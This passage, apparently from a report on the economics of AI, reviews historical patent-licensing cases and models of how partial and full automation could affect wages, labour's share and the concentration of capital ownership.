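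Bell's researchers invented the transistor in 1947, and Bell began licensing it on standard terms in 1952 because its managers did not want to seem greedy during a lawsuit. A licence cost $25,000 in advance, which counted towards later royalties. Citations to patents by the transistor team and their co-inventors then rose by about 52%, though this may overstate the effect of licensing, since few other inventions of the time were as promising. The settlement of 1956 abolished the royalties but made little further difference. This timing suggests that firms cared more about being able to get a licence at all than about its price.

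These results concern patents. More firms building on a technology should mean more competition to sell it, but Watzinger and colleagues did not measure what buyers paid.

### German chemistry in American hands

During the First World War, the US government confiscated more than 4,500 chemical patents belonging to Germans and other enemies. From 1919 it licensed 727 of them to American firms for less than the market rate. *Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) compared 336 narrow fields of chemistry in which firms took at least one licence with about 6,900 in which they took none. It concluded that licensing increased American invention by about 20%, though its simplest comparisons gave 24 to 40%.

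Firms chose which patents to license, so they may have picked fields that were about to grow anyway. Moser and Voena therefore repeated the test using the patents available for licensing instead of those actually licensed, and the results were similar. French inventors, who could not get these licences, did not patent more in the licensed fields.

The gains took years to appear. Firms took out most licences by 1922, but American patenting in the licensed fields did not clearly pull ahead of other fields until 1927, and the largest effects came after 1931. German companies had written their patents to reveal as little as possible. The chemical firm BASF described the temperatures and pressures for making ammonia but left out how to prepare the catalyst, and American firms needed almost a decade to reproduce the process. Du Pont's first batches of indigo dye came out green. Another company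 bought the German firm Bayer's American machinery along with its patents, but could not work out how to make the 63 drugs it was supposed to sell, because the German supervisors were in jail or had been deported.

Like the American weavers in Bessen's study, the chemists had to learn by doing the work. Du Pont's own licences raised its patenting about four times as much as other firms' licences did. A country that gets a design may therefore still need years to learn how to use it. AI that can supply the missing know-how could shorten that delay considerably.

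### Would firms still invent?

*How Schumpeterian Profits Create a Virtuous Cycle of Innovation*, from the American technology think tank ITIF, argues that fewer firms might pay for research if governments opened every patent early. A project that costs $1 billion and has a one-in-ten chance of success is worth funding only if success would bring in more than $10 billion. Buyers benefit from the projects that succeed, but someone also has to pay for the ones that fail. ITIF cites the economist Philippe Aghion's finding that innovation increases with competition up to a point and then declines.

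The patent cases show little sign of such harm. Bell's patenting kept growing roughly in line with comparable firms' patenting, although it moved towards telecommunications. Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that the American licensing was associated with a 28% increase in invention in Germany. But neither case is a good test of what would happen if firms expected to lose their patents. Bell was a regulated monopoly that could count on a return on its spending, and the war took German firms by surprise. In both cases, the government also opened up inventions that already existed. A company deciding whether to spend a billion dollars next year would react differently if it expected the government to take the result.

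### The price of HIV drugs

The clearest evidence on prices comes from HIV treatment in poor countries. A combination of three drugs made HIV manageable from 1996, but it cost $10,000 to $15,000 per patient per year. By 2005 the price in poor countries was about $140. *A Dollar A Day*, Tweel's history for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, divides the fall into three stages.

| Years | Yearly price per patient | Main cause, according to Tweel |
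|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2001 | From over $10,000 to about $1,000 | Activists pressed the patent holders into discounts for pilot projects |
| 2001 to 2003 | From about $1,000 to about $350 | Generic manufacturers entered the market |
| 2003 to 2005 | From about $350 to $140 | The Clinton Health Access Initiative, a charity, helped organise the generic market |

In February 2001, the Indian company Cipla offered AIDS triple therapy for $350 a year to the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) and for $600 to governments, according to MSF's *AIDS triple therapy for less than $1 per day* (2001). Two years later, the patent holders' lowest price for one common combination was $727 and the cheapest generic cost $201, as MSF's *Untangling the Web of Price Reductions* (2003) shows. The price of that combination later fell to $87, according to MSF.

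No one tested this experimentally, and the first and largest price drop came from discounts rather than from sales of generics. The patent holders might have cut prices further on their own. Tweel found no evidence that they would have, but could not reach anyone in the industry to ask. The best comparison is with newer HIV drugs. According to BioSpectrum's *MSF report shows price of older HIV drugs decreasing* (2016), the recommended one-pill treatment cost as little as $100 a year in 2016, while newer drugs remained too expensive for most people who needed them, largely because patents kept generic makers out.

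Generic makers could enter the market because of government policies in several countries. Since the early 1970s, India had allowed patents on ways of making a drug but not on the drug itself. Indian firms could therefore sell any drug they found their own way to make, and they became very good at making drugs cheaply. A 1995 world trade agreement required India to change this law, but gave it until 2005. Brazil, whose constitution gives citizens a right to health care, was spending about $150 million a year on HIV drugs in the 1990s, which gave Indian suppliers their first large market for the drugs' ingredients. Later the Global Fund, an international body that finances treatment, bought generics in bulk, and the World Health Organization checked their quality.

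Other governments tried to limit patent rights. In 1997 South Africa passed a law that would let it import cheaper drugs and override patents. Thirty-nine drug companies sued. The United States at first supported them and suspended trade benefits for some South African goods.

Cheap generics in Africa probably did little to weaken the incentive to invent. Five years after the treatment appeared in rich countries, only about 2% of patients in developing countries were getting it, so the patent holders had few sales there to lose. They earned their money in places like the United States, where their patents stayed in force. Allowing generics in a drug's main market would discourage future research more.

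### What it took for buyers to gain

Rivals needed the legal right to use an invention, the skill to make it and a way to reach customers, and the customers needed money. Governments did not have to arrange all of this. If Nordhaus's erosion rate is about right, a typical innovator's advantage shrank by about a fifth each year, and much of that loss came from ordinary copying and better products. Firms also acquired most of the skill themselves. The US government could give Du Pont the German patents, but Du Pont's chemists had to find out how to make the indigo come out blue.

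Legal access did depend on governments, because the law both creates patents and limits how long they last. In all three cases, a government also opened up inventions before their patents would have expired, or had refused to grant the patents at all. Access to customers needed government action where one company controlled the market, as Bell did. AI could raise the same problem: if rivals cannot get enough computing power or reach users, free access to a leading firm's patents would help them little, just as free licences did little for telephone makers in 1956. And most HIV patients in poor countries could not have paid even $140 a year, so governments and charities had to pay for their drugs.

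None of these decisions was routine in a market economy. The United States took the German patents because it was at war, and it left Bell in control of telephone equipment because the military wanted Bell intact. It withdrew its support for the drug companies' case against South Africa in 1999, after activists made the lawsuit a public embarrassment.

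## Economic models in which AI does part of the work

In all the cases so far, machines did some of the work and people did the rest. Most economic models of AI assume this will continue for at least some years. They treat the economy's output as the product of many tasks, such as reviewing a contract, taking a patient's history or wiring a house. Firms give each task to a person or a machine, whichever costs less. Economists call this the task model, and Restrepo's research review *Automation* (2023) uses it as its starting point.

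### From one contract to the whole economy

Suppose a law firm pays a lawyer £100 to review a contract, and an AI system can do the same review for £64, all of which goes to the owners of computers and data centres. The firm switches to AI. On each review, workers lose £100, owners of capital gain £64 and, if law firms compete, clients save £36.

If the AI cost £99, workers would lose the same £100, but clients would save only £1. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call this "so-so" automation. It is the worst kind for workers because it takes away their tasks while freeing almost no money to spend on other things.

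When the saving is larger, clients order more reviews and have more to spend on other things. The split depends on the elasticity of substitution across tasks, which measures how readily buyers switch to whatever has become cheaper. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets it at 0.5 in a model built for the research institute of the AI company Anthropic. At that value, when the price of a review falls from £100 to £64, clients order about 25% more reviews and spend £80 on them for every £100 they spent before. The other £20 goes to other tasks, many of which still need people.

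With an elasticity of 2, clients would order nearly two and a half times as many reviews and spend £156 on them, shifting money from other work to AI. Published estimates of the elasticity fall on both sides of 1. The value of 0.5 originally comes from a study of only three broad groups of occupations.

AI can also help lawyers instead of replacing them. If a review that took 100 minutes now takes 64, and the price falls in proportion, clients again order 25% more reviews. The firm then needs about 20% fewer hours from its lawyers.

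New tasks can make up for some of the lost work. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language guide to the model, gives the example of a nurse who might have to check how well an AI system decides which patients to treat first. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that new tasks roughly kept pace with automation in the United States from 1947 to 1987, but replaced only about half of the automated tasks over the next thirty years.

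### Why cheap capital raises wages

Automation usually lowers labour's share of income in these models, but wages can still rise. Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher, explained why in a 1965 book, according to Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019).

In a simple example, an economy makes a single good, which sells for £100 a batch. A batch takes 6 hours of work at £10 an hour and 4 days' use of a machine at £10 a day. Then someone finds a method that needs only 3 hours of work but 5.5 machine-days. At the old wage and machine rent, a batch now costs £85, so any firm using the new method makes a profit of £15. Firms want to expand, and they can get as many machines as they like for £10 a day, because manufacturers can always build more. But the number of workers is fixed, so firms bid up wages until the profit is gone, which happens at £15 an hour.

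| | Hours per batch | Machine-days per batch | Hourly wage | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method, machines at £10 a day | 6 | 4 | £10.00 | 60% |
| New method, machines at £10 a day | 3 | 5.5 | £15.00 | 45% |
| New method, machines at £14 a day | 3 | 5.5 | £7.67 | 23% |

Wages rise by half even though labour's share falls by a quarter. Wages would fall only if the new method made machines scarce enough to push their rent above about £12.70 a day.

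Caselli and Manning's *Robot Arithmetic* (2017) proves that, in a model with many goods and many kinds of worker, better technology raises the average wage as long as machines and other investment goods don't become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Most data suggest that investment goods have been getting relatively cheaper. Some workers, even a majority, can still lose, but at least one group must gain. If workers can move freely between occupations, they all gain.

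The proof needs competitive markets, a constant interest rate, and production in which doubling every input doubles output. If AI depended on an input that nobody could produce more of, such as a rare mineral, the owners of that input, rather than workers, could collect the gains. Caselli and Manning also compare economies that have finished adjusting, so their result doesn't show how long workers would have to wait for the gains.

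Over a few years, the most important exception is a shortage of capital. In Allen's account of Britain after 1800, new techniques needed more equipment than the country had, and the owners of capital took most of the gain. The Bank of England's *The Labour Market Impact*, a set of slides on Caselli and Manning's work, points out that workers then suffer from too little investment, not too much. The economist Ben Moll, commenting on the Digitopoly post, wrote that he, Lukasz Rachel and Restrepo had overturned the result by assuming that the supply of capital responds only partly to higher returns. Korinek and colleagues make the same assumption.

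### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues divide American workers into two groups. About 62% are in cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs. The rest do work such as construction or repairs, which AI doesn't affect in this model because the model leaves out advances in robots. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI was involved in about 1.4% of paid work. They describe three possible paths to 2030, without saying how likely each one is.

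| What the scenarios assume for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all paid work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people or firms use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

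Their approximate formula for the average wage has only two parts:

change in average wage ≈ (share of work done with AI × saving on that work) − ⅔ × (rise in the cost of using capital)

The two thirds is capital's 40% share of income divided by labour's 60%. In the substantial scenario, AI does 40% of 30%, or 12%, of the work. It cuts the cost of that work from £100 to £64, as in the contract example, a fall of 0.45 in the logarithms the model uses. Multiplying 12% by 0.45 gives a wage gain of 5.4%. But firms also want many more computers, which raises the cost of using capital by 4.6%. Two thirds of that increase, about 3 points, is subtracted from the wage gain, leaving roughly 2%.

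The full model adds unemployment. Employers cut wages for cognitive work only gradually, so they lay people off, and those people need time to find work in other occupations. Percentages below with a plus or minus sign show the difference in 2030 from an economy without AI.

| Result in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
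| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other occupations | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Total labour income | – | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income | – | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

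Even in the substantial scenario, about 4% of national income shifts from labour to capital in four years, nearly as much as shifted in the United States in the four decades after 1980.

In the extreme scenario, GDP is a third higher, and almost all of the increase goes to owners of capital. The average wage among people with jobs rises by 9.7%, but far fewer people have jobs. Cognitive workers' total pay falls by 31%, while other workers' total pay rises by nearly the same amount of money. Keeping cognitive workers' income where it would have been without AI would take a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare.

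Electricians and builders do so well because their work becomes the bottleneck. If AI speeds up designs and building permits, for example, more projects can start, and each one still needs builders. This result depends on the assumption about robots, since good, cheap robots would directly threaten the 34% wage gain.

Whether cognitive workers mainly lose wages or jobs depends on how fast their wages can fall. In the extreme scenario, if wages adjusted at once, they would end up 42% lower, but only 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If wages adjusted very slowly, they would be 3% higher than without AI, but 24% of cognitive workers would be unemployed.

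The supply of capital matters even more for the average wage. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in the cost of renting capital, and also try other values.

| Extra capital for each 1% rise in its rental cost | Average wage, substantial scenario | Average wage, extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −1.6% | −9.2% |
| 3% (main version) | +2.1% | +9.7% |
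| 6% | +3.7% | +18.3% |
| Unlimited | +5.6% | +30.1% |

The bottom row is Caselli and Manning's case, in which anyone can add capital at an unchanged return. In the top row, the average worker is worse off than without AI. Nobody has measured the right value for AI. Korinek and colleagues admit that five years of saving at historical rates would provide less than 3%. They chose 3% because investors worldwide finance data centres, and builders can finish one in a year or two. Their argument is reasonable, but it makes the predicted rise in average wages by 2030 depend partly on a guess about construction and finance.

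Workers do worst when AI spreads and saves money only as much as in the substantial scenario, but 90% of its use replaces workers, no new tasks appear, displaced workers struggle to change occupations, and capital is slow to arrive. GDP then rises by 7.2%, while total labour income falls by an amount equal to 4.3% of GDP. Compensating cognitive workers would take 84% of the gain in GDP, compared with a little over a third in the extreme scenario.

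### How far labour's share can fall

In *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok turns this relationship between growth and labour's share into a simple test by asking how far the share could fall over ten years before workers' total income dropped below what they would have earned without AI.

Suppose the economy produces 100 today and workers receive 60. Without AI, it grows by 2% a year, so after ten years it produces 122 and workers, still receiving 60%, get 73. If AI raises growth to 5%, output reaches 163, and labour's share can fall to about 45% before workers as a group earn less than they would have without AI. With 10% growth, output reaches 259, and the share can fall to about 28%.

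Tabarrok applied the test to three stylised views of AI:

| View | Yearly growth | Labour share after ten years | Transfer needed to keep total labour income on its no-AI path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic, after Acemoglu | 2.1% | 56.6% | 2.7% of GDP |
| Optimistic, with many new human tasks | 4.1% | 51.4% | None |
| Very fast AI progress, after Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei | 10% | 22.9% | 5.3% of GDP |

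In the last case, workers' share falls by more than half, but about 5% of GDP would make up their loss. Tabarrok concludes that labour's share alone is a poor guide to how workers are doing. The arithmetic is right, and it shows that a falling share doesn't prove workers are getting poorer. But it takes the growth rate as given. If AI replaced three quarters of human work and the economy grew by only 4% a year, the result would be very different.

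In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, a reply to the Anthropic model, Tabarrok (2026) accepts that totals hide losses in particular occupations but argues that time would reduce these losses. An accountant who retires doesn't have to retrain, and a student can choose nursing over accounting without being unemployed. He concedes that this would do little by 2030. This adjustment also works best when change is slow, whereas the growth rates that make compensation cheap require rapid change. How governments might pay for compensation depends on what they can tax.

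### How much growth to expect

Acemoglu is the best-known sceptic about growth from AI. In 2024 he estimated that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year, or 0.7% over ten years, to total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. He reasoned that most of the tasks AI could affect were of low value, too hard for AI to do reliably yet, or both.

Korinek and colleagues calculate the productivity gain as Acemoglu does, by multiplying the share of work AI does by the saving on that work. Their modest scenario reaches the same 0.7% by 2030 and their extreme scenario reaches 13.4%, so the disagreement is mostly about the numbers that go into the formula. Acemoglu's estimate described the AI of 2024, and systems have since become much more capable. But a low estimate could still turn out right if firms are slow to use AI or gain little from it.

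Other economists expect more growth than Acemoglu does, but far less than in the extreme scenario. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, as well as AI professionals, forecasters with a record of accuracy, and the general public, between October 2025 and February 2026. The median economist expected GDP to grow by 2.5% a year up to 2030, compared with about 2% in typical official and private forecasts.

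The researchers also asked about a scenario of rapid progress in which, by 2030, AI outperforms all freelance software engineers, paralegals and customer service agents, and robots can help in any home or factory. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. Even in this scenario, their median forecast for growth was 3.3% a year up to 2030 and 3.5% in the late 2040s. They also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth.

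In Tabarrok's test, with growth of 3.5%, labour's share could fall only to about 52% over ten years before total pay suffered. So if these economists are right about growth, workers have much less protection than in the scenarios with 10% growth.

Karger and colleagues found that the economists they surveyed disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. Their forecasts for growth in the late 2040s, if AI progressed rapidly, ranged from 1% to 7%. Many pointed to slow adoption and infrastructure shortages. The survey closed in February 2026, so it doesn't reflect later developments in AI.

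Growth could also be faster than in the Anthropic model. Korinek and colleagues assume that research still needs a lot of physical work, so faster research adds less than 1% to productivity by 2030 in every scenario. They call this a likely lower bound, and more than one outside economist who read a draft thought it was too low. According to Anthropic, some reviewers saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already showed.

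### What Americans expect

In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults about AI. They asked which of eight tasks AI would be able to do as well as a skilled professional by 2030, how widely people would use it, how much time it would save, and whether it would work alone. They also asked how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation. They then ran the answers through the model, rather than asking respondents to forecast GDP, which few people could do.

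Of the respondents, 52% expected AI to be able to run a small online business without employees by 2030. By the same date, 39% expected it to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, while 40% thought it never would. The median respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight tasks, but expected people to use it for only 40% of what it could do. With the respondents' answers as inputs, the model typically projected GDP 8.6% above its path without AI and unemployment of 4.6%, close to the "substantial" scenario.

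That match shows that many people's views on AI fit a middling forecast, but not that they know what will happen to the economy. The evidence is also limited because only 3,259 people answered all five questions, and the researchers supplied the other inputs, including the supply of capital. The median cognitive worker expected AI to be able to do 27% of their own work by 2030, but the answers about the eight tasks implied that it could do 71% of cognitive work in general.

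### What the models leave out

The Anthropic model assumes that firms compete away their profits, as they do in the £100 batch example. If a few firms controlled the new method in that example and kept a margin of £15 a batch, the wage would stay at £10, and with a bigger margin it would fall. Caselli and Manning show that steady margins need not harm workers, but rising ones can. Nordhaus's model of innovation suggests that margins would rise if AI made products harder to copy or sped up invention more than imitation.

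The model also leaves out demand effects. When a laid-off office worker stops eating out, the restaurant loses customers and a waiter loses a job too. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't produce this spiral. It also omits the extra spending from building data centres, which raises demand. And because all output is a single final good, the model can't reproduce what happened in Britain, where cloth became cheap while bread stayed expensive. This matters because a family that spends most of its income on rent and food would gain little from cheap legal advice.

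In the scenarios, governments don't restrict AI, retrain workers or change taxes in response to it. This makes it easier to see what markets would do by themselves, but a country with 12% unemployment would probably change its policies.

Finally, the model leaves out most differences between workers. Within each of its two groups, everyone earns the same wage, and an accountant who becomes an electrician immediately earns what other electricians earn. In practice, displaced workers who find new jobs typically take pay cuts of 10 to 20%, and those who change occupation lose the most.

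### When automation makes skills more valuable

Differences within an occupation can matter as much as differences between occupations. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson compare two kinds of American clerk who lost part of their work to computers. Since about 1980, accounting clerks' wages have risen by 39% and their employment has fallen by 32%. Inventory clerks' wages have fallen by 13%, while their employment has grown by 175%.

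Accounting software took over the easy parts of accounting work, such as filing and basic arithmetic. The remaining work was harder, so fewer people could do it and those who could earned more. Scanners and software took over the difficult parts of inventory clerks' work, such as tracking stock and calculating prices. The remaining work was mainly counting and stocking shelves, which many more people could do, and the newcomers held wages down.

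Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. They measured the expertise each task required by how specialised the vocabulary in its description was. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations), its wages rose by 18%. When required expertise fell, wages fell in proportion. Simply losing tasks, by contrast, lowered both wages and employment.

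However, average pay in an occupation doesn't fully show what happened to the people in it. Some of the accounting clerks who could no longer meet the standard presumably left, and the 39% doesn't include their later earnings. The data also end before modern AI, at a time when programmers had to spell out every step a computer should follow. AI can use examples to learn skills that nobody knows how to write down as rules, so it can take over expert work that earlier software could not.

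The same AI tool can therefore affect two people in one office differently. A senior programmer who uses it to write routine code has more time to design systems, so pay will probably rise. Writing that code was the expert part of a junior programmer's job, so Autor and Thompson expect starting pay to fall, although more people may enter the field. Firms would also need new ways to train beginners, perhaps through programs like apprenticeships or medical residencies. In medicine, AI that diagnoses illnesses could lower doctors' pay but raise the pay of nurses who take on work that only doctors do now, if the rules allow nurses to do it.

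All of this assumes that AI takes over only part of each job. Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults will still be working in 2030, in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but they are less sure about 2040 and 2050. They point to chess and Go, where a person working with a computer could briefly beat either one alone, until the computers improved and the human partner no longer helped.

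## Economic models in which machines can do all the work

Under full automation, what happened in chess would happen in every task needed for production, including physical ones. Trammell and Patel (2025), an economist and a podcaster, argue in their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* that if such capable machines were also plentiful, almost all income would go to their owners.

### What changes when labour is no longer a bottleneck

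Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, of which workers get 60 and owners of capital get 40. The number of workers stays the same while the stock of capital grows to 10 and then 100 times its original size. A standard production function gives

output = 100 × (0.4 × K^r + 0.6 × L^r)^(1/r), with r = 1 − 1/σ

Here K and L are capital and labour as multiples of their starting amounts, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between them.

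| Elasticity (σ) | Capital | Output | Total wages | Labour share | Income per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1 | 100 | 60 | 60% | 40 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 156 | 146 | 94% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 166 | 164 | 99% | 0.01 |
| 2 | 10 | 348 | 112 | 32% | 24 |
| 2 | 100 | 2,116 | 276 | 13% | 18 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 460 | 60 | 13% | 40 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 4,060 | 60 | 1.5% | 40 |

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 0.5, a hundred times as much capital raises output by only two thirds, because there aren't enough people to use it. Owners of capital compete for workers until nearly all income goes to wages. In practice, they would stop investing long before that.

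When the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour is 2, extra machines stay useful without extra people. Labour's share of income falls to 13%, but wages more than quadruple and end up higher than in the economy where labour's share rose to 99%.

If the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is infinite, a machine can replace a worker in any task at a fixed rate. Adding machines then doesn't raise wages, and labour's share of income falls towards zero because all the growth goes to the machines' owners.

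Adding capital never lowers wages in this table, but an invention that makes machines perfect substitutes for people can. If the economy already has ten times its original capital and an elasticity of 0.5, such an invention raises output from 156 to 460 and lowers wages from 146 to 60.

### How wages can rise and then collapse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models this change as gradual. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform every task people can. In its version of the task model, machines learn the simpler tasks first, and a machine that can do a task does as much of it as one worker.

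One of their examples has ten machines for every worker and tasks that are very poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of 0.2. Their formula gives the following results for an economy with 100 tasks, 100 workers and 1,000 machines. Output and wages are multiples of what they would be if machines could do nothing.

| Tasks machines can do | Machines per automated task | Workers per remaining task | Output | Wage |
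|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 20 | 2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 80 | 12.5 | 5 | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| 90 | 11 | 10 | 11.0 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 11, counting workers | – | 11.0 | 1.0 |

When machines can do 80 of the 100 tasks, the other 20 limit output, so firms pay people a lot to do them. Once machines can do 90, workers have crowded into the last ten tasks and are no longer scarce. Wages fall by about 85% from their peak, although output is higher than ever. Someone who looked only at the years before the peak would conclude that automation was very good for wages.

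With 10,000 machines instead of 1,000, workers would stay scarce until machines could do 99 of the 100 tasks. Wages therefore depend on how fast automation advances relative to investment. Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios, starting from an economy in which machines do 61% of tasks and workers get 66% of income.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise by about 2% a year |
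| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, the rest slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Where some tasks always remain for people, wages in the model keep rising only if automation is slow enough. With the numbers Korinek and Suh chose, capital eventually grows by 18% a year, and wages rise as long as machines take over less than 18% of the remaining tasks each year, but collapse above that rate. At 12%, for instance, wages grow by 12% a year and output by 18%, so workers' share of output shrinks even though they get richer.

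These growth rates illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. The simulations also leave out all technological progress except automation. When Korinek and Suh let AI speed up research, wages and returns to capital both rose. They also found that slowing automation could raise wages considerably, but would sacrifice a growing fraction of output.

### What a replaceable worker earns

In *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), once machines can do a job, the worker's wage settles at what the computing power needed to replace that worker could earn elsewhere. Suppose one unit of computing earns £2 an hour in its best use, and replacing a physiotherapist takes 20 units. The physiotherapist can then charge up to £40 an hour. If far more computing makes the economy grow a thousandfold, each unit still earns about £2 in this model, so the physiotherapist still gets about £40.

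Restrepo separates "bottleneck" work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which doesn't. Energy production is probably bottleneck work, and live music is probably supplementary. In the model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, either alone or alongside people. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, but its pay can't rise above the cost of automating it.

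Labour's share still goes to zero, though perhaps not quickly. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs at least 10^16 operations a second and that all the world's computers in early 2023 could perform about 10^21. By those numbers, eight billion brains had about 80,000 times the capacity of all computers. But a program may need far less computing than a brain to do the same job, so machines could overtake people much sooner than this comparison suggests.

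Restrepo also proves that total wages can't end up below their level before AGI. If 1% of workers separated from the AI economy and worked as people did before AI, they would produce what they used to. If that were more than they earn in the AI economy, separating them would raise total output, so in a competitive market they would already be working that way.

This result is compatible with Korinek and Suh's wage collapse, although the two sound like opposites. Restrepo's starting point is an economy with no computing, and the islanders bring no machines with them. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages also fall to what people would earn without machines, which could be far below what they earn today. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) respond to Restrepo in *Discussion*, calling the benefit to workers "much less assured" and doubting that it holds for a move from today's partial automation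 to full automation.

How wages change on the way to full automation also depends on what holds it back. If computing is scarce, firms automate a task only when it becomes worth the expense, and wages change gradually. If computing is plentiful and only the know-how is missing, pay for a skill drops suddenly when AI learns the last task that required it. Thompson and colleagues think cost could delay automation for a long time. They cite a 2024 study of jobs that computer vision could already do, which found that people would remain cheaper in many of them for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year, though the study covered only that one kind of AI.

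### Scarce land and comparative advantage

Restrepo's proof depends on the islanders having land, so it fails if the AI economy competes for that land. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that when production needs a scarce input that investment can't quickly increase, adding more machine workers lowers what each worker, human or machine, can produce.

In Korinek and Suh's model, a person's pay could fall to what a machine earns for the same work. In the version without scarce resources, a machine that cost £10,000 would earn 50% of that each year, so the person would also earn £5,000. If production also needs a fixed supply of minerals, each new machine adds less output than the last. Investors stop building when a machine earns only enough to cover wear and compensate them for waiting, which in this example take 10% and 4% of its cost a year. The machine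 and the person would then each earn £1,400 a year, whether or not that covered food and rent.

Pay could fall slowly. If minerals take 10% of income, as Korinek and Suh assume, machines and workers combined would have to increase a thousandfold to halve pay. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources take about 5% today, and at that share the same increase would cut pay by 29%. They expect the share to rise eventually, if solar panels and robot factories fill the world. Restrepo replies that AI would also help people find more energy and use land better, and that people own land as well as labour, though this would do little for tenants who own no land.

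A more hopeful argument for workers rests on Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. Suppose an hour of computing can produce £1,000 worth of research or teach ten piano lessons. Each lesson then costs £100 in lost research, so a human teacher who charges £60 will find pupils even if the AI teaches better. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argues that this could keep people in well-paid work however good AI becomes, provided something limits AI but not people. His examples are a shortage of computing power and restrictions on the energy and land that data centres may use.

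The piano teacher's pay depends on computing staying scarce. If computing becomes so plentiful that an extra hour produces only £20 worth of research, the teacher can charge no more than £2. *On comparative advantage and AGI* compares people with horses, which we still keep for entertainment, though in far smaller numbers than before the car. Comparative advantage implies that a person can do something worth paying for, but not that there will be enough jobs or that they will pay enough to live on. A law that reserved farmland for growing food could protect people in a way that no law protected horses, but passing it would be a political decision.

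### Who would own the machines

If most income goes to capital, the distribution of income depends mainly on who owns capital. In 2013 the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will be right under full automation.

They base the first half of that claim on evidence that labour and capital have been complements. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Among countries with similar technology, those with more capital per worker tend to pay a smaller share of income to capital. Inventors have also mostly tried to save labour, which suggests that labour was the scarce input. So when the rich accumulated capital, they lowered their own returns and raised other people's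 wages. The recent rise of capital's share in many countries fits this account less well, but several independent kinds of evidence support it. The account also implies that full automation would remove something that has been holding inequality down.

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything.

| United States | Gini coefficient |
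|---|---|
| Income before redistribution | 0.42 |
| Wealth | 0.75 |
| Shares in listed companies | Over 0.9 |

The richest tenth of American households own 93% of the listed shares that households hold, and the poorer half own 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Much of what poorer families own is housing, which would be of little use to an automated economy. The price of a typical American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so most of the house's value comes from the building and the neighbours rather than the land.

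Trammell and Patel expect income inequality to settle at a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95 if everyone saves at the same rate and earns the same return. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Unequal returns would push inequality even higher. If a family with $1 million earns 5% a year, a family with $100 million earns 7%, and both reinvest everything, the richer family goes from 100 times as wealthy to about 257 times as wealthy in fifty years. New entrepreneurs currently disrupt old fortunes, but under full automation, machines that somebody owns would do the work of entrepreneurs.

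Part of the gap in returns comes from investments that small savers can't make. Privately held firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% in 2025. Trammell and Patel attribute the rise to the growing importance of know-how and other assets that outsiders struggle to value. When they wrote, an ordinary pension saver could not buy shares in Elon Musk's AI company xAI directly. *Let them eat Nvidia chips*, a review of their essay, adds that far fewer companies went public after 2021.

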